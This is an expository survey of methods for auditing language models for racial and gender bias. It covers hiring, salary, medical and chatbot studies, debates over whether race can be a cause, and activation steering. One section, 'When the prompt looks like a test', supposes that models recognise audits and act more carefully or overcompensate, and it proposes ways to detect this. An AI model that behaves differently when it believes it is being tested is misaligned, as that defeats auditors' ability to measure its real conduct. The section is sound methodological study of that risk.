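Most hiring audits vary only the applicant, but Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) also varied the job advertisement in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*. They wrote two versions of each of 20 advertisements, keeping the job title the same. The inclusive version welcomed candidates from underrepresented backgrounds, while the "coded-exclusion" version used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit". Six small open models played recruiters and rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend the job to a candidate whose race was stated in the prompt. In a separate test, the models played a job seeker of a stated race and rated their own interest in the job.

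The table shows each group's average score minus the average for White people, calculated from the published averages.

| Role of the model | Group | Inclusive advertisements | Coded-exclusion advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Black | +1.29 | +0.09 |
| Recruiter | Hispanic | +1.22 | +0.25 |
| Recruiter | Asian | +1.10 | +0.53 |
| Job seeker | Black | +0.37 | −0.54 |
| Job seeker | Hispanic | +0.41 | −0.15 |
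| Job seeker | Asian | +0.32 | −0.07 |

An audit of the recruiter role would show a large advantage for Black candidates if it used only inclusive advertisements, and almost none if it used only coded-exclusion advertisements. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe the coded wording as a penalty for non-White candidates. Those candidates' scores did fall further than White candidates' scores, but in the recruiter role they started higher and remained slightly above them. The gaps changed sign only in the job-seeker role.

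The inclusive advertisements expressly invited minority candidates, which may also have led the models to favour them. Many real advertisements contain a similar equal-opportunity paragraph, so an auditor who copies such an advertisement into every prompt may be measuring the paragraph's effect.

Gender gaps also changed with the wording of the advertisement. In the recruiter role, women had an advantage of 0.42 points for advertisements with words such as "collaborative" and "supportive", but were 0.13 points behind for those with words such as "competitive" and "decisive". The job titles also differed between these two sets, but the result was similar when the models were shown only the descriptions.

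Kitahara and Yamaguchi conclude that this effect largely disappeared in the job-seeker role, because women's scores did not change significantly between the two kinds of advertisement. Men's scores changed significantly only after adjusting for differences between the models' average scores. But with the competitive wording, women's scores fell by 0.12 points and men's rose by 0.23, so the gap between them still changed by 0.35 points. Testing each group separately can miss such a change, whereas an interaction term would test for it directly.

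### Instructions and assigned roles

The instructions can change a gap even when the model receives the same résumé. Keita and colleagues asked five models to estimate a salary for each version of a résumé, "based on the name only" in one request and on the entire profile in another. Both requests included the full résumé. The models also acted as either a regular recruiter or a senior expert with fairness training. The table shows how many dollars higher the average estimate was for the male versions.

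| Model | Regular recruiter, name only | Regular recruiter, entire profile | Senior expert, entire profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2,297 | 1,130 | 829 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1,774 | 899 | 756 |
| DeepSeek | 3,486 | 1,924 | 1,763 |
| Llama | 1,009 | 2,082 | 2,715 |
| Mistral | 4,846 | 2,088 | 2,301 |

Men had the advantage in every setting. With the entire profile, the gap ranged from 0.98% to 2.82% of the average estimate for women. Directing attention to the name roughly doubled the gap in most models but halved it in Llama. The fairness-minded senior role reduced the gap in three models and increased it in two, so such a role is not a dependable remedy. Part of the senior data for Llama and Mistral came from later reruns, which makes that comparison less certain.

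### Models that act as agents

An *agent* is a model that takes actions through software, such as searching a database or sending an email. Small preferences might build up over several steps. Morla and colleagues looked for this in hiring, lending and triage by comparing direct decisions with decisions made under three more elaborate instructions. The first asked the model to reason step by step, the second asked it to imagine a debate between an advocate and a sceptical reviewer, and the third let it request one more piece of information before deciding. As a further control, they added text of the same length as the reasoning instruction that didn't ask for reasoning.

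The gaps did not grow steadily with the complexity of the instructions. For Anthropic's Haiku in hiring, the spread between the six groups was 0.98 times what random variation would produce when it decided directly, 1.02 times with reasoning, 0.99 times with the debate and 0.88 times with the information request. Haiku asked for more information about 16.7% of Black women and 8.3% of White women, but the rates did not differ significantly across the six groups.

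One selection ratio changed noticeably. When Anthropic's Sonnet decided directly, it advanced 50.0% of White men and 64.6% of Black women, a ratio of 0.77, which fails the four-fifths rule. With the imagined debate, its lowest ratio was 0.88, which passes. But each rate comes from only 48 decisions, so a few different answers would have changed whether the model passed.

These results provide little evidence about agents that take actions. Every condition was a single request, no tools ran, and a model that asked for information received none. A working agent might search for an applicant's name and find different material for different groups, or contact some applicants' referees more often. Morla and colleagues cite a simulation in which several agents performed credit scoring and bias emerged that the researchers could not attribute to any single agent. An auditor of such a system would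 have to run the whole process for each cue, control the tools' responses, and record the intermediate actions as well as the final decision.

### The person as the user

In the audits described so far, the model assesses someone else or plays a role, but a chatbot more often answers the person asking. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2025) tested six of OpenAI's own models in this setting. ChatGPT can store a user's name, and at the time it had access to the name in about 15% of chats. The researchers generated new answers to the first messages of real chats, using different stored names, and had GPT-4o compare the answers.

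One message was a request for five simple projects for "ece", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Users named Ashley received education projects about half the time, and users named Anthony only 5% of the time. Because answers vary by chance, the researchers subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of harmful stereotypes. If Ashley's rate is exactly 50%, a random pair of answers, one for each name, follows the stereotype with probability 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.475 and reverses it with probability 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.025. If raters considered every pair that follows the stereotype harmful, the score for this message would be 0.45.

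A name has much less opportunity to affect the response to most messages. GPT-4o-mini's score for harmful gender stereotypes was below 1% in all nine subject areas. Open-ended tasks such as writing a story had the highest stereotype scores. A test on 100,000 chats found no significant difference in the quality of the model's answers by gender or race. The findings on race are weaker than those on gender because GPT-4o's ratings agreed less with human ratings on race. The correlation was 0.86 for gender but only 0.34 for the comparison of Hispanic and White names.

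Auditors cannot infer how a model treats its users from how it treats job applicants. Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, point out that a model could pass every hiring test and still give some users vaguer career advice or poorer medical information. The outcomes also differ, because advice is not a yes-or-no decision and can vary in content, tone and completeness. Tests that change only the name also miss part of the problem, because they send the same message for everyone, while people from different groups write differently and ask about different things.

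### A medical audit with little room for a gap

The pain audit by Young and Matthews shows how the choice of cases and model settings can limit what an audit finds. In all 50 of its clinician-written cases, the expert who wrote them would have offered an opioid. Nine of the 17 model configurations tested on these cases offered one to the White man at least 95% of the time, so no other patient could be offered one much more often. Finding no gap in those configurations is therefore weak evidence that there would be none in cases where the decision is harder.

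The configuration affected the answers much more than the patient's demographics did. The White man received the high dose in 6% of one configuration's answers and 93% of another's. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned before answering, its pain ratings rose by 0.35 to 0.38 points and it offered opioids 9 to 13 percentage points less often. The largest difference in pain ratings between the White man and any other patient was only 0.17 points.

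Reasoning significantly changed only one of the differences between patients. With names as cues, DeepSeek's ratings for Black men fell by 0.21 points relative to those for White men. The ratings for Hispanic men, Asian men and Asian women also fell by about 0.15 points relative to those for White men, which suggests that the ratings for White men had changed. An interaction can therefore come from a change in the reference group, so the auditor should check each group's average in each setting before explaining the interaction.

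### Why the directions differ

The type of answer requested may explain many of the contradictions. Salary estimates favoured men in the study by Keita and colleagues, and advice on prices, salaries and chances of success favoured White men in the study by Haim and colleagues. By contrast, scores and interview decisions favoured women and minority candidates in the Texas applications and in the tests by Karvonen and Marks. A model may reproduce the pay gaps in its training data when it estimates a salary, while its later training against discrimination may affect its interview decisions. None of these studies tested this directly by asking the same models for both a salary and an interview decision about the same applicants.

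The audits also used different demographic cues. Haim and colleagues gave every Black person the surname Washington and every White person the surname Becker, so a reaction to either surname would look like an effect of race. Keita and colleagues added stereotyped descriptions to their résumés, such as "people manager" for women and "technical lead" for men. In a follow-up with 300 résumés, they crossed the descriptions with the names, titles and pronouns. For the regular recruiter, a male name, title and pronoun alone raised the estimate by 1.2% to 1.5% in three of the four models tested, but had no significant effect in GPT-4o-mini. The male-coded descriptions raised it in all four.

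Newer models also tend to favour different groups from the oldest ones. So when two audits differ in both model and setting, comparing them cannot show which difference affected the results. Gaebler and colleagues recommend auditing each application separately.

### When the prompt looks like a test

A model may recognise an audit, for instance because the prompt is short and artificial, mentions race for no reason, or uses names from a famous experiment. It might then answer more carefully than in normal use. If recognition is equally likely for every group, the result is a mixture:

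observed gap = r × (gap when the model recognises the test) + (1 − r) × (gap when it does not)

Here r is the share of prompts that the model recognises. If r is 0.8, and the gap is 0 points for recognised prompts and 5 points for the others, the overall gap in the audit is 1 point.

A model might overcompensate when it recognises a test. If Black names had an advantage of 3 points in recognised prompts and a disadvantage of 2 points in the others, with r = 0.4, the audit would report no gap. The reported gap can also be larger than the true one, because recognition can create a gap if it depends on the cue. Suppose recognition raises anyone's chance of approval by 10 points, and the model recognises 60% of prompts with Black names but only 20% of those with White names. Black names would then appear to have an advantage of 4 points, even though race has no other effect on the decisions.

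The evidence so far is indirect. In the study by Karvonen and Marks, bare prompts showed smaller gaps than realistic ones, as expected if models recognize bare prompts as tests, but the instruction to be selective could have had the same effect. Gaebler and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to follow anti-discrimination guidance, which came close to announcing a test, and the gaps remained. Young and Matthews expected names to reveal a disadvantage that explicit racial labels might hide, but neither cue revealed one. *FairFund-Bench* compares transparent prompts, which highlight the demographic differences, with disguised ones, which obscure them among varied appeals. The design is useful, but the varied appeals change the task as well as the chance that a model recognizes the test.

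An estimate from a recognisable test is still a valid measure of what the cue did in that test, but it may not apply in normal use. An auditor can reduce this doubt by using the application's own instructions and real documents, leaving out any mention of fairness, and putting only one person in each request unless the application compares people. The auditor can also add a statement to some of the prompts that the request is part of a bias audit. If the gap differs between prompts with and without the statement, recognition matters for that model. If the gap stays the same, the result is less informative, because the model may have recognised the test anyway or may not react to recognition.

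### Choosing settings and reporting the range

The best source of settings is the model's intended use. An employer could draw past advertisements, instructions and applications at random from its own records, then test every cue with each combination of the three. A developer who doesn't know how customers will use a model needs a wider range of settings, including selective and lenient employers, rating and ranking, and reasoning switched on and off. Changing one feature at a time shows the effect of each but can miss interactions between them. For example, a selective employer might increase the effect of a coded advertisement.

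The regression should then let the gap differ between settings. With inclusive advertisements and White candidates as the reference categories, the recruiter scores in the study by Kitahara and Yamaguchi give

score = 7.16 + 1.29 Black − 1.00 exclusion − 1.20 (Black × exclusion)

for Black and White candidates. The coefficient of 1.29 is the racial gap with inclusive advertisements only. Adding the interaction gives 1.29 − 1.20 = 0.09, the gap with coded-exclusion ones. The average gap is 0.69 if both kinds are equally common, but 1.17 if nine advertisements in ten are inclusive, so the auditor should choose the weights to match the intended use and report them.

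When an audit covers many settings, a random effect for the gap is more practical than a separate interaction for each setting. It also separates real variation in the gap from noise, which would make the estimates differ even if the true gap were the same in every setting. The auditor should therefore report the estimated standard deviation of the true gaps alongside the observed range.

These figures also give a *prediction interval*, a likely range for the gap in a new setting of the same kind. Suppose ten settings have an average gap of 1.0 point with a standard error of 0.7, and the true gaps have a standard deviation of 2.0. The 95% prediction interval is roughly

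1.0 ± 2.26 × √(2.0² + 0.7²)

or −3.8 to +5.8 points, where 2.26 replaces the usual 1.96 because there are only ten settings. The 95% confidence interval for the average is much narrower, from −0.6 to +2.6 points. An employer whose own setting was not among the ten should rely on the wider interval, which here leaves even the direction of the gap uncertain.

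## What a coefficient shows about cause

### The quantity an audit estimates

Within the setting it tests, an audit with assigned cues measures a causal effect, but the effect is of something narrower than race or gender. Write Yₜ(c) for the model's probability of answering "yes" to template t when the cue is c. Replacing a White name with a Black name in that template has the effect

τₜ = Yₜ(Black name) − Yₜ(White name)

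and an audit with T templates estimates the average effect:

τ = (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_T) / T

If each group has several names, each Y is an average over those names. In a fully crossed design, the race coefficient of a linear regression on the probabilities equals τ.

This notation comes from the potential outcomes framework, which defines an effect as the difference between what happens under one treatment and what would have happened under another. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, explain the fundamental problem of causal inference, which is that researchers see only one of the two outcomes. Experiments on employers therefore compare averages and rely on randomisation.

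With a language model, an auditor can observe the answers to two prompts that differ only in the demographic cue. If the system keeps no memory between requests, neither answer affects the other, so any difference beyond random variation must come from the cue. When testing every cue with every prompt would take too many requests, the auditor can assign cues to prompts at random, which supports the same claim but only on average.

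Seeing both outputs in a pair also reveals effects that cancel out. In Gao and colleagues' hiring audit, GPT-3.5-turbo's decision changed with the name in 5.8% of the pairs, but the changes went in both directions and left a net gap of 2.1 points. An experiment on employers can estimate the net gap, but not how many decisions depended on the name.

The design supports a claim such as "replacing White names with Black names lowered the approval rate in these prompts by two points". Claiming that *race* lowered the rate requires a further inference, and scholars disagree about how to justify it.

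### Whether race can be a cause

The statisticians Donald Rubin and Paul Holland coined the slogan "no causation without manipulation", meaning that a variable is a cause only if an experimenter could in principle change it. Race seems to fail this test. *Potential Outcomes And Causal Effects of Immutable Characteristics* (Greiner, 2007) describes two objections. The first is that nobody can change a person's race. The second is that people have their race from birth, so almost everything else about them comes later. A comparison of Black and White applicants with equal schooling therefore controls for something that race may have influenced.

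An audit has the same problem even though its applicants are fictitious and the auditor only edits text, because the edit is interesting only if the text represents race.

#### The perceived trait as the treatment

*Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (Greiner and Rubin, 2011) proposes studying the effect of perceived race instead of actual race. An experimenter can change what an employer believes about an applicant without changing the applicant, and the belief begins at a definite moment. The researcher may hold fixed whatever happened before that moment, including the applicant's schooling. This fits the purpose of most hiring audits, which is to find out whether an applicant would have got the interview if the employer had thought they were White, rather than what life the applicant would have led as a White person.

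The choice of moment involves a moral judgement. In the 2007 blog post *Timing Is Everything*, Greiner writes that the approach works well only if we are willing to excuse the decision maker for everything that came earlier. The law usually doesn't hold an employer responsible for discrimination in an applicant's schooling, so a study of hiring can hold education fixed. But when a university spends less on women's sport because its female students show less interest, we may want it to counteract the earlier stereotyping that probably shaped that interest. An auditor makes a similar choice when writing templates. If every fictitious applicant has an unbroken career, the audit cannot show how the model treats career breaks, which are more common among women.

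Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, objects that perceived race cannot simply replace race as the cause. A hiring manager's perception of an applicant cannot explain why the applicant has fewer qualifications, although earlier discrimination might. A callback experiment also doesn't depend on knowing who perceived the applicant's race, or when. Treating perceived race as the cause is even harder with a language model, because it is unclear what would count as the model perceiving a race. Defenders of this approach could use "perception" for whatever information the model takes from the cue, but then "the effect of perceived race" means little more than "the effect of the cue".

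#### Race as a bundle of elements

In *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, Sen and Wasow (2016) divide race into elements and study the effects of those that can vary separately. Wasow and Sen (2025) give surnames and skin tone as examples in their lecture slides, *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*. They report that about 90% of Americans with the surname Washington are Black and 98% of those with the surname Yoder are White. They also cite research in which skin tone explained more economic variation than racial categories did in Haiti, where most people identify as Black, while the categories played a larger role in Guatemala.

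This view has the advantage of specifying what the researcher changed. An audit that varies names measures the effect of names, and we should not expect skin tone or dialect to have the same effect.

Weinberger replies that the view doesn't explain why auditors choose the names they do. Replacing Emily with Anne also changes a name, but we learn nothing about race from it. The names in the 2004 résumé experiment mattered because they carried information about race, which makes them proxies for race rather than parts of it. Sen and Wasow could answer that birth records and surveys link names to race, so their theory doesn't have to. But their theory still has no rule for combining the effects of separate elements into an effect of race.

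#### When the category includes what the auditor holds fixed

A third position is that "the effect of race, all else equal" has no clear meaning. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) develops this argument using graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to departments with few places. The standard causal analysis splits the influence of sex into a direct effect on admission and an indirect effect through the choice of department.

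An auditor of an admissions model could easily estimate the direct part by crossing gender with department. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to the assumption behind the split, called *modularity*, which is that one link can change while everything else, including the meaning of "sex", stays the same. They compare sex with being Catholic. Attending Mass and believing in the resurrection are part of what Catholicism is, not effects of it in the way that a broken window is an effect of a thrown rock. An "effect of being Catholic" estimated with all of them held fixed would therefore be the effect of something else. They argue that the association of mathematics with men is likewise part of what sex means in our society.

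Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's 2024 paper applies the argument to perception. In an imagined society that believes in witches, observers who saw a woman in a pointed hat wave a stick would see a witch casting a spell. If she made the same movements in a flat hat, they would see a woman waving a branch. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also cite research in which people were more likely to regard a push as violent when they thought the person pushing was Black. Two résumés that differ only in the name may likewise mean different things to a reader.

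Names chosen to signal race can also suggest social class. If assumptions about class are part of perceiving race, matching the names on class removes part of the effect the auditor wants to measure. Otherwise, matching keeps a separate effect of class out of the estimate. The regression cannot show which view is right, so the auditor has to say what "race" includes. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not object to empirical tests that state this openly.

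Weinberger accepts that race may be a social status, but denies that this rules out local tests. He borrows an example from Kohler-Hausmann, in which Non-Royals step off the pavement for Royals, who wear purple capes and carry sticks. Giving a Non-Royal a cape and a stick would be a good test of whether passers-by treat the two groups differently, though it would not explain why Royals have their status. Weinberger calls this *signal manipulation*, which means changing a signal from its usual value for one group to its usual value for the other. Changing names in an experiment is informative about race because names track race outside the experiment, even though nobody's race is changed.

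He also describes where the method stops working. Academics restaged a 2016 debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump with actors of the opposite gender, who copied the candidates' words and gestures. Many in the audience reacted worse to the male "Clinton" than they had to the original, partly because he smiled so much. This doesn't necessarily show that Clinton faced no gender bias, because people may read a man's smile differently from a woman's. A fair comparison might need to change the smiling too, and then other gestures, with no clear place to stop.

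Weinberger's account seems the most useful for an audit that changes a name on a résumé, because it explains why the result concerns race and why that result is limited. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's criticism is stronger when many features of a text suggest who wrote it, as in a long conversation with a chatbot.

### One race, four cues

Weinberger adds that it should not matter which signal an experimenter changes, provided the signals account for the whole influence being tested. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether different cues for the same group lead to the same conclusion. They used 14.8 million prompts in which a user asks whether to see a doctor, what starting salary to request, or whether someone's treatment of them is illegal. They chose questions whose correct answer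 doesn't depend on the user's race or gender.

They used four types of cue to signal whether the user was Black or White. In separate requests, they asked each model to guess the user's race. The last three columns of the table show how often each model guessed "Black" when the cue was meant to signal a Black user.

| Cue | How the prompt carried it | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
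| Label | A stored note stating the user's race | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| Name | A stored note giving a first name, from three lists of 200 | 4.7–11.2% | 0% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Dialect | The request itself, in African American Vernacular English | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| Dialogue history | Earlier chats by people whose race was on record | 0.1–1.7% | 0% | 0.2% |

GPT-5 nano translated the requests into dialect, and a native speaker checked all 546 translated components and corrected two. The names came from the lists by Rosenman, Tzioumis, and Elder and Hayes, and the dialogue histories came from two public datasets.

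For each prompt, the researchers measured how far each cue moved the answer from the one given without a cue. They then checked whether different cues for Black users moved the same prompts in the same way. The effects of the three name lists correlated with each other at about 0.99. The correlation was about 0.84 between names and labels, about 0.7 between dialogue history and the other cues, and only about 0.49 between dialect and the other cues.

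Changing the type of cue altered this pattern much more than changing the race. Black and White versions of the same cue correlated at about 0.98, while different cues for the same race correlated at about 0.66. The high correlation between races does not mean that the racial gaps were small, because a constant gap does not affect correlation. If Black names lowered the chance of a "yes" by exactly five percentage points in every prompt, the correlation would still be 1.

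Tonneau and colleagues measured the gaps by dividing the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users, separately for each cue. They repeated this in nine *cells*, one for each combination of three tasks and three models. In eight cells, at least two cues gave ratios on opposite sides of 1, with 95% confidence intervals that did not overlap. Gender comparisons also reversed in this way in eight cells.

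Some of these reversals are clearer than others. GPT-5.2's ratios for legal advice ran from 0.959 to 1.024. If a third of White users received a "yes", the share of Black users who did would range from 1.4 percentage points lower to 0.8 points higher. Llama's ratios for legal advice ran from 0.950 to 1.000, so its "reversal" is between a disadvantage and practically no difference. The test required that the two intervals not overlap, but not that both exclude 1.

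The researchers also calculated how often an audit with a single cue would have reached a different conclusion from the most common one. They classified each cue's result as favouring Black users, favouring White users or showing parity, and compared it with the most common result in its cell. For race, 23 of 71 results (32.4%) disagreed with the most common result, and for gender 22.6% did. Tonneau and colleagues describe this as misstating the direction of the gap, but a cue that showed parity where the others showed a gap also counted as disagreeing. In two of the race cells, only three of the eight cues gave the most common result.

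Dialect produced a different result from the most common one in six of the nine cells and dialogue history in five, while names rarely did. Dialect and dialogue history both change much more than the user's apparent race. Dialogue history raised the prompt's average reading level by about five school grades and brought in other topics, while dialect lowered the reading level by 0.65 grades. Dialect also had no White counterpart, so the researchers compared it with the standard-English prompt without any cue. The dialogue results come from 50 sets of conversations per dataset, so there are far fewer independent cases than prompts.

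The study is strong evidence that an effect measured with one cue may not hold for another, but weaker evidence that models often favour opposite races depending on the cue. This fits the bundle view well. It is also a problem for the perception view, because OLMo 2 never guessed "Black" from dialect, yet dialect produced larger disparities in it than in any other model. Weinberger could reply that a cue that involves rewriting the whole request is not a clean signal of race. That seems right, but it means an auditor must show that a signal is clean before treating its effect as an effect of race.

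### Why the inferred race does not settle the matter

If models respond to the race they infer, the guesses in the table might be a better measure than the cue. Tonneau and colleagues fitted a regression for each cell that included the inferred race, the race the cue was meant to signal, the reading level and a separate intercept for each prompt. For GPT-5.2's salary advice, the coefficient was +$1,239 for an inference of "Black" instead of "White" and +$238 for the intended race. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the models' behaviour follows their inferences more closely than the cue.

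A coefficient on a model's inference about race may describe the data correctly, but it does not estimate the inference's effect. The researchers assigned the cues, but the models produced the inferences, so the prompts that led to a guess of "Black" may differ from the others in ways besides the guess.

Suppose a model's salary advice depends only on whether the user's name is rare. It suggests $91,000 for rare names and $90,000 for common ones. Half of the names in each racial group are rare, and the model predicts "Black" only for the rare Black names.

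| Names | Share of prompts | Model's guess | Average advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare Black names | 25% | Black | $91,000 |
| Common Black names | 25% | White | $90,000 |
| White names | 50% | White | $90,500 |

Black and White users receive the same average advice, $90,500, so the effect of the cue is zero. But a regression on both the cue and the inference gives two nonzero coefficients, neither of which is an effect of race. The coefficient is +$1,000 for an inference of "Black" (the difference between the first two rows) and −$500 for a Black cue (the difference between the second and third rows).

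Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2016) warn in *Explaining Causal Findings Without Bias* that researchers often control for a variable on the path from cause to outcome to see whether the effect disappears, and that this can bias the estimate, a problem called *post-treatment bias*. Here both the inferred race and the reading level lie on that path, because the cue changes them.

The coefficients also change when other variables are added to the regression. For OLMo 2's legal advice, the coefficient for a guess of "Black" was −0.015 on its own, −0.017 after the researchers added the intended race, and +0.048 after they added the reading level. Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge that the guesses are not direct evidence of causal mechanisms. The models made them when separately instructed to classify the user, and may not have made them when giving advice.

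An auditor can get closer to a causal answer by assigning the supposed intermediate step as well. Acharya and colleagues recommend the *controlled direct effect*, which is the effect of the cause when the intermediate variable has a fixed value:

CDE(m) = average of Y(dialect, m) − average of Y(standard English, m)

If m is a note stating that the user is Black, the auditor sends every request in both dialects with the same note. Any remaining gap between the dialects could not come from a difference in stated race. The note might not hold the model's inference about race constant in every case, and it may have effects of its own, but the auditor has assigned both the dialect and the note.

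### What happens inside the model

Even a well-identified effect of a cue does not show how the model produces that effect. The model could represent the user's race internally and use that representation, or it could respond directly to a rare word or a topic. To distinguish between these mechanisms, researchers have to change the model's internal state and observe the output.

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) tested five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters for *implicit personalisation*, in which a model adapts its answers to demographic attributes that the user hints at but never states. For each of 50 scenarios, they generated a five-turn conversation with hints, such as a mention of a Kwanzaa celebration, and a matching conversation with neutral details. Both ended with the same request for five films. Hints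 that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations of all five models, while hints that the user was White changed none.

A language model processes text in layers, each of which passes on long lists of numbers called *activations*. The researchers first used *activation patching* to find the layers that mattered. They ran the model on the neutral conversation but replaced the activation at one layer with the one from the conversation with hints. They then calculated how much of the difference in the output this reproduced:

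share reproduced = 1 − D(patched, hinted) / D(neutral, hinted)

D measures how much two sets of next-token probabilities differ. If D is 0.20 between the neutral and hinted conversations and falls to 0.05 after patching, the layer reproduces 75% of the difference.

In the layers with the highest shares, a larger difference between the two activations usually went with a larger change in the recommendations. For hints that the user was Black, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.85 across the models and two measures of change. A correlation like this could arise without the activation causing the change, so the researchers also intervened on it. They averaged the differences into a single direction v and subtracted part of it from the activation h while the model wrote its answer:

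h′ = h − α(v · h)v

In Qwen3-8B, subtracting the direction with α = 5 lowered the share of films associated with a racial group by 0.128 in conversations that hinted at both race and age. Subtracting a random direction of the same size changed the share by only 0.001. This control matters because almost any large disturbance could change a model's output. General abilities changed little, with accuracy on a broad knowledge test falling by at most 2.8 percentage points across the three models tested this way. However, α = 1 is enough to remove the direction completely, and α = 5 reverses the activation's component along it and makes that component four times as large as it was originally. The result therefore shows that the direction can control the output, but it is weaker evidence of how much the original signal contributed.

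The removal was often imprecise. The researchers tried 18 combinations of model, attribute pair and target attribute. Films associated with the target became significantly less common in seven of them, and the other attribute stayed unchanged in only three of those seven.

Yan and colleagues also cannot separate a demographic signal from its topic. A model might recommend films about Black culture after a mention of Kwanzaa because it represents the user as Black, or because the conversation was about Kwanzaa. A further control could keep the topic without implying that the user is Black, such as by having a teacher ask about Kwanzaa for a lesson.

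The natural next step after a regression audit is to remove the internal direction, repeat the audit, and see whether the coefficient shrinks, as Karvonen and Marks did for hiring. This requires access to the model's internals, so outside auditors cannot do it with closed models.

### Which stage of training

A coefficient estimated from a finished language model's outputs does not show whether the gap came from the original training text, examples of good answers or later training on human preferences. To narrow this down, a developer could run the same audit on copies of the model saved before and after each stage. If the gap appears only in the later copy, something in that stage produced it, though perhaps only by bringing out an association the model had already learned.

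To identify the cause within a training stage, the developer would have to train two copies of the model that differ in one respect, such as whether the preference data includes examples about discrimination. Ideally, the developer would repeat each run with different random starting points. Copies from early in training may not follow instructions, so comparing written answers could confuse a change in bias with a change in format. Token probabilities are a better outcome to compare, provided "yes" and "no" together account for most of the probability in every copy.

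### Whether the difference is unjust

The regression shows that two groups received different outputs. To call the difference unjust, the auditor also needs an argument about what each group should have received. Tonneau and colleagues provide one by restricting their questions to cases where race and gender should not matter. In other cases a difference may be appropriate. Yan and colleagues note that films suited to a child's age may benefit or protect the child, so making a model ignore age entirely could do harm.

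Sometimes the moral question even determines which comparison counts as the effect. Weinberger discusses a legal example in which an employer fires a man for being married to a man. Suppose a model recommended dismissal in the same pattern:

| Employee | Married to a man | Married to a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Man | Dismissed | Kept |
| Woman | Kept | Dismissed |

If the auditor holds the spouse's gender fixed, changing the employee from a man to a woman reverses the decision, so gender has an effect. If the auditor instead keeps the couple same-sex, the decision stays the same and gender has no effect. Both descriptions fit all four decisions. Choosing between them requires deciding whether protection against sex discrimination covers sexual orientation, which can't be settled by collecting more data.

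### What harm follows in use

Harm depends on how often people send the relevant cues, how much the output changes and how people use the output. If 10% of a group's requests are in a dialect that lowers the rate of "yes" answers by 4 percentage points, and the other 90% contain no cue that affects the output, the group's average rate falls by 0.4 points. An audit that puts the cue in every prompt would measure the full 4 points, which is correct for people who always write in the dialect but overstates the effect on the group as a whole.

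What happens after the model answers also matters. A person advised to ask for a lower salary may ignore the advice, or may accept less pay for years. An auditor could measure this by randomly giving users different advice and tracking what they request and what employers offer. For a hiring tool, the employer's records would show whether recruiters follow the model's recommendations and whether a rejected applicant gets another review. Such a study should use the finished product, because a chatbot might explain its advice, add a warning or ask another question first. Tonneau and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 through its developer interface and allowed only one-word or numerical answers.

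## Audits in which the demographics were not assigned

Some auditors use essays, applications or conversations by real people whose race or gender is on record, instead of assigning demographic cues in templates. These texts include details that templates leave out, such as dialect, career history and choice of subject, but groups may differ in all of these at once. The regression coefficients therefore describe associations, and the auditor has to decide which other differences to control for in order to interpret them.

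### A gap that disappears within each topic

Suppose a chatbot refuses 20% of legal questions and 2% of cooking questions, no matter who asks. Half of group A's questions are legal, compared with a tenth of group B's.

| Questions | Group A refused | Group B refused | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Cooking | 2% | 2% | 1 |
| All | 11% | 3.8% | 3.1 |

Suppose the measured outcome occurs in 20% of responses to legal questions and 2% of responses to other questions, in both groups. If legal questions make up half of group A's questions and 10% of group B's, group A's overall rate is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11%, and group B's is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2% = 3.8%. A logistic regression with group as its only variable, and group B as the reference category, gives group A a coefficient of 1.14, which is an odds ratio of 3.1. When the auditor adds a dummy variable for legal questions,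 the group coefficient drops to zero and the new variable gets a coefficient of 2.51.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes a similar problem with the groups that prompts mention. Some groups appear more often in toxic prompts, so raw refusal rates exaggerate some differences between groups. After adjustment for toxicity, the gaps reached 1.16% in Llama 3 8B and 2.16% in the European model Teuken.

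### ProPublica's regression on risk scores

The best-known regression of this kind, in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), predates today's language models. COMPAS is commercial software that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend, and Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica ran a logistic regression on the scores of 6,172 defendants. The outcome was a medium or high score rather than a low one, and White defendants were the reference category for race. The controls were gender, age band, number of prior offences, type of charge, and whether the defendant reoffended within two years.

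The coefficient for Black defendants was 0.477 (standard error 0.069), an odds ratio of 1.61, but ProPublica reported that Black defendants were "45 percent more likely" to get a higher score. That figure holds for the reference profile, a White man aged 25 to 45 who faced a felony charge, had no prior offences and did not reoffend. With the intercept of −1.526, his chance of a higher score is 17.9%, and adding 0.477 raises it to 25.9%, which is 45% higher. For the same man with ten prior offences, the chance would rise from 76% to 84%, a relative increase of only 10%.

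The controls roughly halved the log-odds gap, from about 0.98 to 0.48. The unadjusted figure comes from a slightly larger sample, in which 58.8% of Black defendants and 34.8% of White defendants had a higher score, an odds ratio of 2.68.

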